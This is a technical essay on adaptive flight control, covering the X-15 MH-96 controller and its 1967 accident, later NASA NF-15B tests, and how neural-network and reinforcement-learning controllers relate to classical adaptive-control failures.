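### Slack, filters and slow actuators

Two jets, an F-94 and an F-101, had already flown with adaptive controllers when engineers connected the MH-96 controller to a full-size working copy of the X-15's control system. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the problems that then appeared.

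The X-15's mechanical linkages had more slack than those of the F-101. The slack absorbed small movements, so the loop was effectively open, no oscillation reached the filter, and the gain rose past its limit. When a larger disturbance took up the slack, the loop closed and the excessive gain made it shake. This mattered most during re-entry, when the gain began at its maximum and the control effectiveness rose quickly. Engineers slowed the servos to match the actuators, which could move the tail at no more than 26° per second, and made the gain changer reduce the gain faster.

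On an X-15 with the simpler fixed-gain system, feedback had excited a structural vibration of the tail. The adaptive MH-96 used much higher gains, so it needed a deep notch filter to remove a narrow band of frequencies around the vibration. The filter also delayed lower-frequency signals, and this delay caused limit cycles. Engineers settled on a shallower notch and lower gains.

Adaptive controllers could not remove the actuators' speed limit. In the simulator, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one drove the tail at its maximum rate, and the aircraft's response departed from the reference model. The X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for pitch and roll, moving them together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll, so a large pitch command could leave no tail movement available for roll.

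### NASA's assessment after 65 flights

NASA judged that the controller gave nearly the same response in almost all aerodynamic conditions, without requiring its designers to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately. It also coped with changes to the aircraft, such as a coating on some flights that made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other but did not affect handling.

The controller was reliable too. Two persistent failures affected its performance in 65 flights, and pilots noticed only one of them. Technicians on the ground found eight other failed components. When one of the two parallel channels in an axis failed, the gain changer in the other could make up the lost gain.

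Pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally in most phases of flight. The fixed-gain aircraft's damping varied but stayed high enough for pilots not to notice the difference. The adaptive aircraft was better in thin air, especially during re-entry, because its higher gain damped oscillations before the air loads built up. In an assessment printed with the report, one pilot called it vastly superior in those phases. Some of that advantage came from features a fixed-gain controller could also have had, such as automatic attitude hold and a single stick for the tail and the control rockets.

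The report also lists two serious faults. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise contained components at the frequency the gain changer monitored, so it often lowered the gain when it should not have. The gain also sometimes rose above the stability limit, and the aircraft's motion diverged. On two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available tail movement.

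Thompson and Welsh were more sceptical in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, an earlier NASA paper based on the same flights. They found no substantial improvement in handling, even for an aircraft with the X-15's range of speed and altitude. They doubted that ordinary aircraft needed adaptation, since fixed-gain X-15s had flown satisfactorily beyond six times the speed of sound. The comparison supports them for aircraft that stay in the atmosphere, but pilots rated the MH-96 better for re-entry.

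### The flight of 15 November 1967

The 65th flight carried several experiments, including a motor-driven probe in a wing-tip pod. The probe had never been on a high-altitude flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
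| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment and exceeds the planned bank angles; the nose begins to drift slowly to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:32:51 | The aircraft passes its peak at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams begins to steer with the manual rocket control |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
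| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters a steep inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The controller enters a limit cycle, moving the tail surfaces at 26° per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

According to Thompson and Welsh, the gain changer affected the early part of this sequence because the gain also determined when the MH-96 switched on the small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail. The MH-96 had no direct measurement of air density for this purpose, so it used its own gain. It automatically switched the rockets on when the gain rose above 90 per cent of the maximum, which indicated thin air, and off when the gain fell below 60 per cent.

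Electrical noise lowered the gain, which switched the rockets off for most of the coasting phase. Adams had no cockpit indication that they were off. The tail was still effective when the rockets first switched off, and they happened to be working again just before each scheduled manoeuvre. The reduced gain removed most of the aircraft's automatic steering at this altitude, though it would have done little harm lower in the atmosphere.

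Adams then switched to manual control, apparently misread the main attitude display and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. When the nose pointed 90° away, the aircraft went into the spin.

The opposite error followed when large commands and fast rotation saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation that would normally have reduced the gain. All three gains rose to their maximum. As the aircraft fell out of the spin into thicker air, the control surfaces became more effective, but the pitch gain stayed high. The tail surfaces began to move up and down together through a total of 20°, at their maximum rate of 26° per second. A full cycle at that rate takes about 1.5 seconds, so there was time for roughly eleven in the 17 seconds before the aircraft broke up. Adams could no longer control pitch or roll effectively, because both used the same surfaces. The loads eventually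 exceeded the structure's strength.

### Why a rate limit can cause a limit cycle

If the command is a sine wave too fast for the actuator, the control surface moves at constant speed in one direction until it meets the command, then reverses. This produces a triangular wave that is smaller than the command and lags behind it. A describing function represents such a nonlinear part by its gain and phase lag for a sine wave of a given size. For a rate limit, it gives these values.

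| Peak rate demanded, as a multiple of the limit | Gain | Extra phase lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 0° |
| 2 | 0.64 | 38° |
| 3 | 0.42 | 58° |
| 5 | 0.25 | 72° |

The extra lag depends on the size of the command, so a loop can be stable for small movements and unstable for large ones. In the simplified pitch loop with τ = 0.1 seconds, suppose K·M is 10 per second, half the stability limit, and the surface can move at no more than 26° per second. A small disturbance dies away, an oscillation that swings the surface about 8° each way at about 5 radians per second sustains itself, and a larger one grows. In a real aircraft, the limited travel of the servo or the surface would eventually stop the growth and leave a limit cycle.

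If we ignore those travel limits, the simplified loop recovers from upsets of any size only if K·M times the total delay of its lags is less than 1. The delay here is 0.2 seconds, so K·M must be below 5, a quarter of the ordinary stability limit. If a structural filter added 0.05 seconds of delay, K·M would have to be below 4.

The MH-96 was meant to run close to the ordinary limit, far above such a threshold. But K is constant in this calculation, so a fixed controller with too high a gain could also enter the limit cycle. The distinction between high gain and adaptation as the cause is central to the dispute about the accident.

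Marino and Sodja use the same method in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* (2026) to study actuators with limited speed and acceleration. They note that such limits can destabilise a loop and that researchers have hardly explored their combined effect.

### The explanation based on lost control effectiveness

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface from 80 seconds into the run until its end.

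The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and fell into a spin, and its adaptive gains showed a limit cycle. Dydek and colleagues concluded that the loss had changed the aircraft so much that no gain the MH-96 chose was adequate. By their account, the controller failed because it had too few adjustable parameters and no proof of stability.

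Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. It combined a fixed design, scheduled over ten flight conditions, with an adaptive part whose parameters had a preset bound. It also calculated how much of the tracking error came from control surfaces reaching their maximum angle, and excluded that part from the adaptation. With the same simulated failure, the aircraft completed its flight. They even claimed that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller.

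The simulation shows that a large, lasting loss on one side could have been more than the MH-96 could handle. It is much weaker evidence about what happened in 1967, because the 80 per cent figure is an assumption. The real disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Thompson and Welsh describe intermittent gain reductions and a brief disconnection of the servos, not a permanent loss on one side. Dydek and colleagues wrote that no flight recordings of the accident were available and worked from a published history, although Thompson and Welsh had published plots of the pitch gain and servo position from that flight.

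The simulation also did not reproduce some events of the flight. The wing-rocking manoeuvre stayed within its planned size, and the simulated aircraft never left the spin, whereas Adams's did. More importantly, the actuator model limited the surfaces to 30° either way but did not limit their speed. A smooth oscillation of 10° each way with a period of 1.5 seconds needs a peak speed of about 41° per second, which the real actuators could not reach. The model therefore leaves out the speed limit that the tail surfaces were hitting before the break-up.

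The test of the replacement controller has the same gap. Dydek and colleagues attribute its success partly to extra measurements and a better fixed controller, but they compared the whole design only with the MH-96, so the test can't show how much the adaptation contributed.

They returned to the accident in a longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). Its replacement controller again allows for limits on the size of the control input. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) also handles limits on how fast the input can change. It adds a filter to the control path to account for the rate limit and modifies the adaptive laws to match.

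### The explanation based on filters and rate limits

In 2017, Jeb Orr published a different explanation, having reproduced the limit cycle and traced it to structural filters whose designers had not allowed for actuators reaching their maximum speed. The filters' lag was acceptable while the control surfaces could follow their commands, but not when the actuators' rate limit added more lag. Orr found that the dynamics of the adaptation were not a causal factor.

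This explanation fits the evidence from the last 17 seconds better. It accounts for the constant speed of the surfaces, and NASA's engineers had found before the first flight that the notch filter's lag produced limit cycles. According to a summary of the 2014 review by NASA, describing functions made this oscillation understandable, and in Orr's view, designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

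Orr's explanation covers only the limit cycle at the end of the accident. It is consistent with the earlier finding that a falling adaptive gain had switched off the steering rockets, but it does not explain why the pitch gain was so high after the spin. A fixed gain of the same value might have produced the same oscillation, but the MH-96's gain was that high because its designers wanted the highest gain possible and its gain changer had stopped detecting oscillations.

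Orr had earlier given a different account. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* (2012), Orr and VanZwieten wrote that saturated electronics had disabled the gain adaptation under large commands, and that this contributed to the loss of the aircraft. Both accounts may be right, since a gain stuck too high can sustain a limit cycle without changing. But the 2017 analysis is not independent of NASA's review. According to a speaker's biography from ACGSC, a committee of aerospace control engineers, Orr was the review's technical lead and a flight-control specialist for the Space Launch System, a NASA rocket with an adaptive controller descended from the MH-96.

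Thompson and Welsh blamed the accident only partly on adaptation, which still seems the most defensible view. They thought that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But they wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical limits.

### The instruments, the ground crew and the motor

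The 2014 review started earlier in the chain of events, with the probe's motor. This was a commercial part with a high-voltage component that arced in thin air. It had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, so engineers assumed it would be safe everywhere. Barshi and colleagues name management's failure to require environmental tests as an underlying cause. They say the immediate cause was the combined failure of the aircraft's design and ground control to warn Adams about control problems and unreliable data.

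The ground crew had several signs of trouble. The data they received became erratic one minute after release, and its altitude and speed readings did not match the radar. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments, and later the loss of the dampers. One controller noticed unusually large servo movements during the wing-rocking manoeuvre and reported a control problem. The flight controller still kept telling Adams that the flight looked good, the last time 36 seconds before the report of a spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft could very likely have been saved if ground control had abandoned the experiments at the first clear signs of a malfunction.

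The main attitude display made matters worse. It had a normal mode and a precise-pointing mode, and it did not clearly show which was in use. Adams had selected the precise-pointing mode, but his later steering inputs were consistent with reading the display as if it were in normal mode. Such inputs would have increased the heading error instead of correcting it.

The original investigators suspected that vertigo played a part. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that they recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and installing a heading indicator in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments.

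These findings make the controller less responsible for the spin, but not for the break-up. Barshi and colleagues say that the MH-96 induced the limit cycle and that the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. They add that the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. But his workload was extreme by then, and nothing in the cockpit showed what the adaptive gains were doing.

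### A jammed tail surface on the NF-15B

Almost four decades later, NASA tested an adaptive controller on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. The controller was meant to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failure, and it used several of the repairs described earlier. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which engineers simulated a jam by freezing the left half of the horizontal tail.

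A fixed controller used a simple model of the aircraft to calculate the surface movements needed to follow a reference model. Neural networks for pitch, roll and yaw added corrections. Each network was little more than a weighted sum of commands, errors and a few measurements, so most of its weights acted like the adjustable gains of an ordinary adaptive controller. The adaptive law included a leak proportional to the error, as in e-modification. It also had limits on the weights and a dead zone 20 per cent wider than the errors seen in simulations of moderately aggressive flight.

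With half the tail frozen, a pitch command produced half the normal pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the NF-15B on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst and anything below 4 is satisfactory. Both gave it a 2 for precise tracking when nothing had failed. Their ratings with the failure were as follows.

| Position of frozen surface | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
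|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal trim position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two attempts without adaptation, probably because the pilot had learned to fly with the failure. No improvement attributed to the network was larger. However, Pilot A found the aircraft more responsive in pitch with adaptation, and in one of those runs the network reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent near the aircraft's natural frequency.

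The two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights from each flight into a linear model and varied them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch command. It reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the aircraft's response in roll. Changing one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 would have restored a normal response.

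The adaptive law didn't make this change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, though errors that small still mattered to the pilot. A narrower dead zone would have let the roll network respond, but it might have made the controller too sensitive.

The pilots' adjustment may have made learning harder. They had begun to move the stick diagonally to pitch without rolling, so pitch and roll commands rose and fell together. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest this could have affected how the weights changed. The same difficulty arises when a controller holds a constant set point.

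The tests show how a repair can prevent one kind of instability but leave the pilot with another. They included only two pilots and a few runs, so they can't establish how often such a controller helps or harms.

### Better margins that kept moving

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a second test of the same controller. The aircraft's canards, two small movable surfaces ahead of the wing, normally turned in response to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engineers multiplied this movement by a negative number to make the aircraft less stable. Without adaptation, a multiplier of −1.75 left it almost neutrally stable.

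This change makes the control loop's gain too low, so the table shows the phase margin and how far the gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, adaptation off | Phase margin, adaptation on | Tolerable fall in gain, off | Tolerable fall in gain, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° | 25% | 41% |
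| −1.5 | 17° | 46° | 18% | 44% |

The adaptation clearly helped here. At −1.5 it more than doubled the phase margin, and the aircraft followed its reference model more closely. This is stronger evidence than the pilot ratings because Bosworth measured the aircraft's response directly. The margins are approximate, though, because the calculation holds the weights at their average values.

In flight, the weights did not settle, especially after the larger changes in stability. Each set of measurements ended with a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. Near the end of the sweep, the aircraft could no longer follow the command, and the resulting error kept changing the weights. Bosworth repeated the sweep at −1.5 without resetting the controller. One weight reached its limit, the loop gain rose further, and a resonance began to appear at about 15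 radians per second.

The loop's gain had been too low after the simulated failure, but continued adaptation was now making it too high, which again reduced the stability margin. Bosworth pointed out that the adaptive law received no measurement of this margin, so it would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun. Pilots do not normally perform frequency sweeps, but Bosworth thought that gusts or an abrupt avoidance manoeuvre could have a similar effect. The proposed improvements were to include the margin in the adaptation and to make the reference model less demanding when the aircraft could not match it.

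### A return to the X-15's idea

The L1 controllers flown on the Learjet and the subscale transport rely on a filter to protect the stability margin. The controller that Orr and VanZwieten described for large rockets instead detects oscillation, as the MH-96 did, but its normal state is different. When the rocket behaves as expected, a fixed controller steers it, and the adaptive part multiplies that controller's output by 1, leaving it unchanged.

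The adaptive law raises this multiplier when the rocket departs from its reference model and lowers it when fast oscillations appear in the command to the engines. When neither signal is strong, a leak returns the multiplier towards 1. In one example the multiplier can range from 0.5 to 2, because the fixed controller has a gain margin of 2. Unlike the MH-96, this controller can find its gain without making the rocket oscillate.

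The upper limit doesn't fully prevent instability, because Orr and VanZwieten allow designers to set it slightly above the gain at which the normal rocket would become unstable. This lets the controller compensate if a failure weakens the effect of the engines' steering, but safety then depends on the filter detecting oscillation in time. Orr and VanZwieten argue that digital filters can't saturate as the MH-96's electronics did. But the actuators that swivel a rocket's engines are relatively slow and still have a maximum speed, so the describing-function test is still relevant.

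In 2013 NASA tested prototype software for the Space Launch System on an F/A-18 fighter, which imitated the rocket's pitching motion on more than 100 simulated trajectories, including extreme cases. The flights tested the adaptive law with real sensors and actuators, but the aircraft could not reproduce the rocket's bending or sloshing fuel, two of the effects that limit how far the gain can safely rise.

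## Do neural-network and reinforcement-learning controllers inherit these failures?

The neural networks on the NF-15B were small sets of adaptive gains that changed in flight. For many learned controllers, by contrast, engineers train a network with thousands of weights on recorded or simulated data, then fix the weights before use. The network, called a policy, turns measurements into control inputs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, scores each result with a numerical reward, and changes the policy's weights to increase the total reward. Whether such a controller can drift or burst depends on what still changes in service.

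### Frozen weights, internal memory and learning in service

The simplest design is a frozen policy, whose output depends only on the present measurements and the command. It is a fixed controller, although usually a nonlinear one.

A second design also has frozen weights but keeps a memory of recent measurements. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one for a 31.5-gram drone. A recurrent network, which feeds part of its own output back into itself, estimates the outside forces on the drone and passes the estimate to the policy. The flight tests used payloads of up to 25 per cent of the drone's mass, some hung from a string and some fixed to the end of one arm.

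In the third design, the weights change during operation, as they did on the NF-15B. The table shows which classical failures can occur in each design.

| Failure | Frozen policy | Frozen weights with memory | Weights that change in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter drift | no | only within the memory's limits | yes |
| Bursting | no | only within the memory's limits | yes |
| Instability from adapting too fast | no | yes | yes |
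| Phase lag from unmodelled dynamics | yes | yes | yes |
| Training data that do not cover the new loop | yes | yes | yes, at every update |

The drone's estimator, in the middle column, is a gated recurrent unit, a common type of network whose internal numbers always stay between −1 and 1. This bound works like projection, because it stops the memory from growing without limit. But the memory still closes a second feedback loop around the plant. Even with fixed weights, a recurrent network that has learned to respond too quickly can destabilise a plant with neglected lags, as a filter with too wide a bandwidth does in L1 adaptive control.

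### A frozen policy after a change in friction

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* gives an example of a frozen policy performing worse after the dynamics change. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm took about 200,000 steps to train a simulated two-legged robot to run. After the policy had run for some time with its weights frozen, the experimenters halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. The robot's performance dropped sharply because the policy still applied torques suited to the original damping.

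The experimenters then let the policy choose joint angles instead of torques and added an adaptive controller to each joint to reproduce the original response. The robot could run again, but only with several precautions. The experimenters adapted one gain per joint, kept it between −0.3 and 0.3, and used an adaptation gain of 10⁻⁷ because larger steps caused instability. They also replaced the usual tracking error with one-step prediction error, so the classical proof no longer applied.

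Designers can also prepare the frozen policy for change by training it on many simulated variants of the plant, which is called domain randomisation. In their review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) accept that this compensates for part of the mismatch between training and use. They add that it sacrifices some performance, by an amount designers cannot easily predict.

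### Approximation error as unmodelled dynamics

A network never reproduces a plant exactly. da Silva Lima and Bessa (2026), in *Learning-Based Control of a Single-DOF Aero System*, show how the remaining error enters the loop. They simulated a rig that tilts by means of two rotors. A conventional control law used a rough model of the rig, and a trained network supplied an estimate of everything the model left out. If e combines the errors in angle and speed, the loop reduces to

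de/dt = −λ·e + q,

where λ is a gain the designer chooses and q is the network's approximation error. If q never exceeds ε in size, e ends up no larger than ε/λ. With λ = 3, as in their simulations, an approximation error of 0.3 leaves e within 0.1.

Part of q may come from the loop itself, although this calculation treats it as an outside disturbance. The simulated motor had only 61 per cent of the strength that the controller's model assumed, so part of what the network had to estimate was proportional to the voltage, which the controller sets. If q can be as large as ε + L·|e|, where L measures how fast the approximation error grows with e, the limit becomes ε/(λ − L). With L = 2 it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and with L = 3 or more there is no limit.

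A network that receives only the present angle and speed also cannot represent the phase lag of an actuator it does not measure, however many neurons it has. That lag remains in the loop, as it did in the Rohrs example.

### A stability theorem that covers neural networks

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends the self-tuning regulator to models that include common neural networks. At each step the regulator fits the model's parameters to all past data by least squares, then picks the input that would put the next output on target if the fitted model were correct. Li proves that the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest value possible, even if the data never identify the true parameters.

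The theorem has conditions:

- The parameters lie in a known bounded set.
- The difference between any two candidate models grows no faster than linearly with the signals. This excludes the fast-growing plants that no controller can stabilise.
- The model can be inverted to find the required input, and the plant satisfies a nonlinear version of the stable-zeros condition.
- The fit is close to the best possible at every step, which is a heavy computation for a large network.

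A further theorem covers unmodelled dynamics. Let q now be whatever the best model in the set leaves out, and suppose that

|q| ≤ δ·(1 + the size of recent outputs and inputs).

This is the case above in which the error grows with the signals. Li proves that there is a threshold δ₀ below which the average squares of output and input stay bounded. The tracking error then exceeds the noise by a part that vanishes with time and a part that remains, which is at most a constant times

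δ^(4/(d+2)),

where d is the number of parameters. With two parameters the exponent is 1, so halving δ halves this bound. With 1,000 parameters it is about 0.004, and reducing δ a hundredfold lowers the bound by less than 2 per cent. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but for large networks the theorem says little about accuracy. It also limits only long-run averages, so it permits occasional large peaks.

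Li notes that adding layers or neurons may bring the model closer to the plant, which reduces δ, but can also make the output more sensitive to changes in the weights, which lowers the threshold δ₀. A bigger network is therefore not necessarily safer. Each layer can multiply a change made by the layers before it, so if each can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, three later layers enlarge it by up to 3.4 and nine by up to 38. Schoellig and colleagues describe a training method that rescales the weights to keep these factors small, though the restricted network may fit the plant less well. Nobody has yet worked out the best compromise, and Li leaves it to future research.

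### A perfect fit that doubles the error

Li also gives an example in which the model fits every measurement exactly and the loop still diverges. The model is

y(t+1) = u(t) − 2·y(t)·b(y(t) − θ),

where b is a narrow bump that equals 1 at zero and vanishes beyond a distance of 0.25. The parameter θ sets where the bump is. Its true position is 0, there is no noise, and the output starts at 1.

When the output is 1, the real plant is well outside the bump and its next output follows the input. But the regulator has no data yet, so it may place the bump at 1 in its model. It then applies an input of 2 to cancel an effect that does not exist, and the output becomes 2. The new measurement rules out a bump at 1 but not at 2, so the regulator may move the bump to 2, and the next output is 4. The output keeps doubling even though the model fits all the past data perfectly at every step.

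Confining θ to a bounded set, as the theorem requires, stops the growth. If θ must lie between −10 and 10, the output rises to 16, where no permitted bump can reach it, and returns to zero at the next step. The regulator is then stable in the theorem's sense, even though its output peaked at 16 times the starting value.

The example uses the worst of many models that fit the data equally well. Large networks can also fit the same data equally well but differ where there is no data, and the designer does not fully control which fit training produces.

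### Certainty equivalence and regret

Like the classical self-tuning regulator, Li's regulator relies on certainty equivalence. Machine-learning researchers have studied this approach mainly on the linear quadratic regulator, in which the plant is linear with random noise and the penalty at each step is the usual weighted sum of squared error and control effort. If the plant is known, a standard formula gives the best feedback gain. A certainty-equivalence controller puts estimates of the plant into that formula, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes.

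The usual measure of success is regret. Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, define it as

Regret(T) = the sum over T steps of (actual cost − J),

where J is the average cost per step of the best controller for the true plant. The best algorithms achieve a regret that grows roughly as √T, so the average extra cost per step tends to zero.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) explains where the square root comes from. The controller adds random noise to its input in order to learn, with a variance that shrinks as 1/√t:

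1. The cost of the added noise is the sum of 1/√t over all steps, which is about 2√T.
2. The information gathered by time t also grows as √t, so the squared error of the estimates shrinks as 1/√t.
3. Near the best gain, the cost curve is flat, so a small error in the gain adds a cost proportional to its square. This also adds up to about √T.

More noise would increase the first loss, and less would increase the second. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) shows that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general.

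### What regret leaves out about the first few hundred steps

Regret is the total extra cost, so it does not show when that cost occurred. After a million steps, a regret of √T is 1,000. A controller could reach that total through an extra cost of 0.001 at every step, which would go unnoticed in an aircraft, or through a single step on which the state is 32 times its normal size, which might destroy the aircraft.

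Many of the proofs also begin with a loop that is already stable. The algorithm in *Naive Exploration* needs a stabilising controller to start with. It runs that controller with added noise in periods that double in length, and switches to its own design only when the estimates are accurate enough to pass a safety test. *Regret Analysis of Certainty Equivalence Policies in Continuous-Time Linear-Quadratic Systems* (2022) assumes that the loop remains stable during learning, and suggests a stabilising first policy or a short preliminary learning period to ensure this. Bounds that rely on these assumptions therefore cannot show that learning is safe from the start.

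Even a first controller that stabilises the plant may perform poorly at the start. *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control* (2020) simulated a plant with three states in a chain. Under the first controller, each state kept half its value at every step and passed four times its value to the next state. All the poles were at 0.5, well inside the stability limit of 1, but a disturbance of 1 in the first state grows to 24 in the third within three steps and is still 15 after six. The regret from roughly the first 200 steps exceeded all later regret.

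Some methods deal with the transient directly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) designs each new controller to stabilise every plant consistent with the data so far. In 500 simulated runs, its controllers did better than those of other methods when data were scarce, judged by how each would perform if learning stopped at that point. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) proves a regret of order √T and an upper bound on the probability of violating a constraint at each step.

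Fisher and Annaswamy return to model reference adaptive control. Their method keeps the loop stable without a stabilising initial controller or added noise. In their simulations, its regret was similar to that of existing methods that had a good initial controller and enough exploration, and much lower than that of existing methods that lacked either. Like classical methods, however, it requires prior knowledge of the system. The uncertainty must enter where the input can cancel it, and the designer must know bounded sets that contain the parameters, which usually means knowing the sign of each input's effect.

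### Exploration and persistent excitation

The noise these algorithms add, called exploration, resembles the probing signals that provide persistent excitation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* describes a common exploration rule, taking a random action with some small probability, as a form of random persistent excitation.

Persistent excitation is the less demanding condition, because it only has to reveal a fixed number of unknown parameters. The classical convergence proofs in reinforcement learning assume no such structure and require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A plant with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 combinations to cover. With continuous states, no algorithm can try every combination, so a network has to generalise to those it hasn't tried.

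They also have different aims. Exploration is meant to find actions that earn more reward, and it can leave parts of the plant that don't affect the reward untested. But a policy that has stopped exploring because it performs well receives the same uninformative data as a regulator at a constant set point. If its weights continue to change, those data don't prevent them from drifting.

Exploration in simulation takes only computing time, but every random action on a real plant is a disturbance, so engineers usually do most of the exploration before the controller enters service.

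### Learning between repeated trials

In *Rohrs' Example Revisited*, Altın and Barton tested whether learning is safer when the controller accumulates its corrections from one trial to the next instead of continuously. They used the Rohrs plant with the same reference model and starting gains, and repeated a five-second movement many times. At each moment of a trial, the controller took the gains from the same moment of the previous trial and added the product of the present error and the measured signal. Each moment therefore has its own integrator, which runs from trial to trial.

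Altın and Barton proved that this learning rule has infinite gain, like the adaptive law in the original example. When the plant matched its model, the error shrank towards zero. When they included the neglected factor, they obtained the following results.

| Command | Disturbance | Error from trial to trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2·sin(4t) | none | falls for 2 trials, then grows until the simulation breaks down at the ninth |
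| 1 | none | falls for 3 trials, then grows |
| 0 | constant, 1 | falls for 9 trials, then grows |
| 0.1 | 0.01·sin(8t) | falls for about 25 trials, then grows |
| 0.1 | 0.1·sin(4t) | keeps falling after an initial transient |

An engineer who stopped the fourth run after 20 trials would have seen only improvement. In the second run, the ordinary adaptive controller already followed the constant command well during each trial. The repeated learning was meant to remove the brief error at the start of each trial as well. Removing that error required a fast response, at frequencies where the model was wrong, and the output oscillated by the eighth repetition.

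Iterative learning without adaptive gains is easy to fix with a low-pass filter that removes fast corrections before the next trial. Altın and Barton doubt that filtering would work as well in the adaptive version. Their results come from simulations of one plant, but controllers commonly accumulate corrections from trial to trial. For example, a company might retrain a robot's policy every night on that day's recordings. A week of improvement would not prove that this process is stable.

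### Small drones with extra weight and wind

Most of the recent hardware tests of learning controllers use small drones, which are cheap and easy to disturb. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a controller used a neural network to predict the motion of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and chose its control inputs from those predictions. The experimenters trained the network in simulation and then attached a payload that raised the drone's mass by 35 per cent. In flight, the controller adapted only 100 numbers, about 1 per cent as many as the network has weights.

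With adaptation, the drone sagged below its target height of 1 metre but returned to it in about seven seconds. Without adaptation, it stayed too low. Adaptation also reduced the position error by 21 per cent on a figure-of-eight path and by 26 per cent on a circle. The baseline was the same controller with its network frozen, so the test shows that adaptation helped this controller, but not that the task needed a network. An ordinary integral term would also remove a constant error in height.

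*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) compares more designs. Its tests used a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. The drone flew partly just above a box, where the air pushes back on the propellers, and also through wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second. The table gives the root mean square position error in centimetres.

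| Controller | Near the box | In wind |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, all online updates on | 6.41 | 8.80 |
| Kernel method, both online updates off | 14.41 | 10.78 |
| Learned policy with an L1 disturbance estimate | 7.12 | 9.95 |
| Learned policy that infers conditions from recent flight | 8.64 | 9.39 |
| Predictive control with an L1 disturbance estimate | 9.72 | 10.99 |
| Predictive control with a model learned in flight | 8.25 | 9.91 |

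Learning during flight more than halved the kernel method's error near the box, where conditions changed abruptly. In wind, it reduced the error by only 18 per cent, leaving it just 0.6 centimetres below that of the frozen policy that infers conditions from recent flight. The experimenters also had to use a small step size to prevent noisy measurements from causing aggressive updates.

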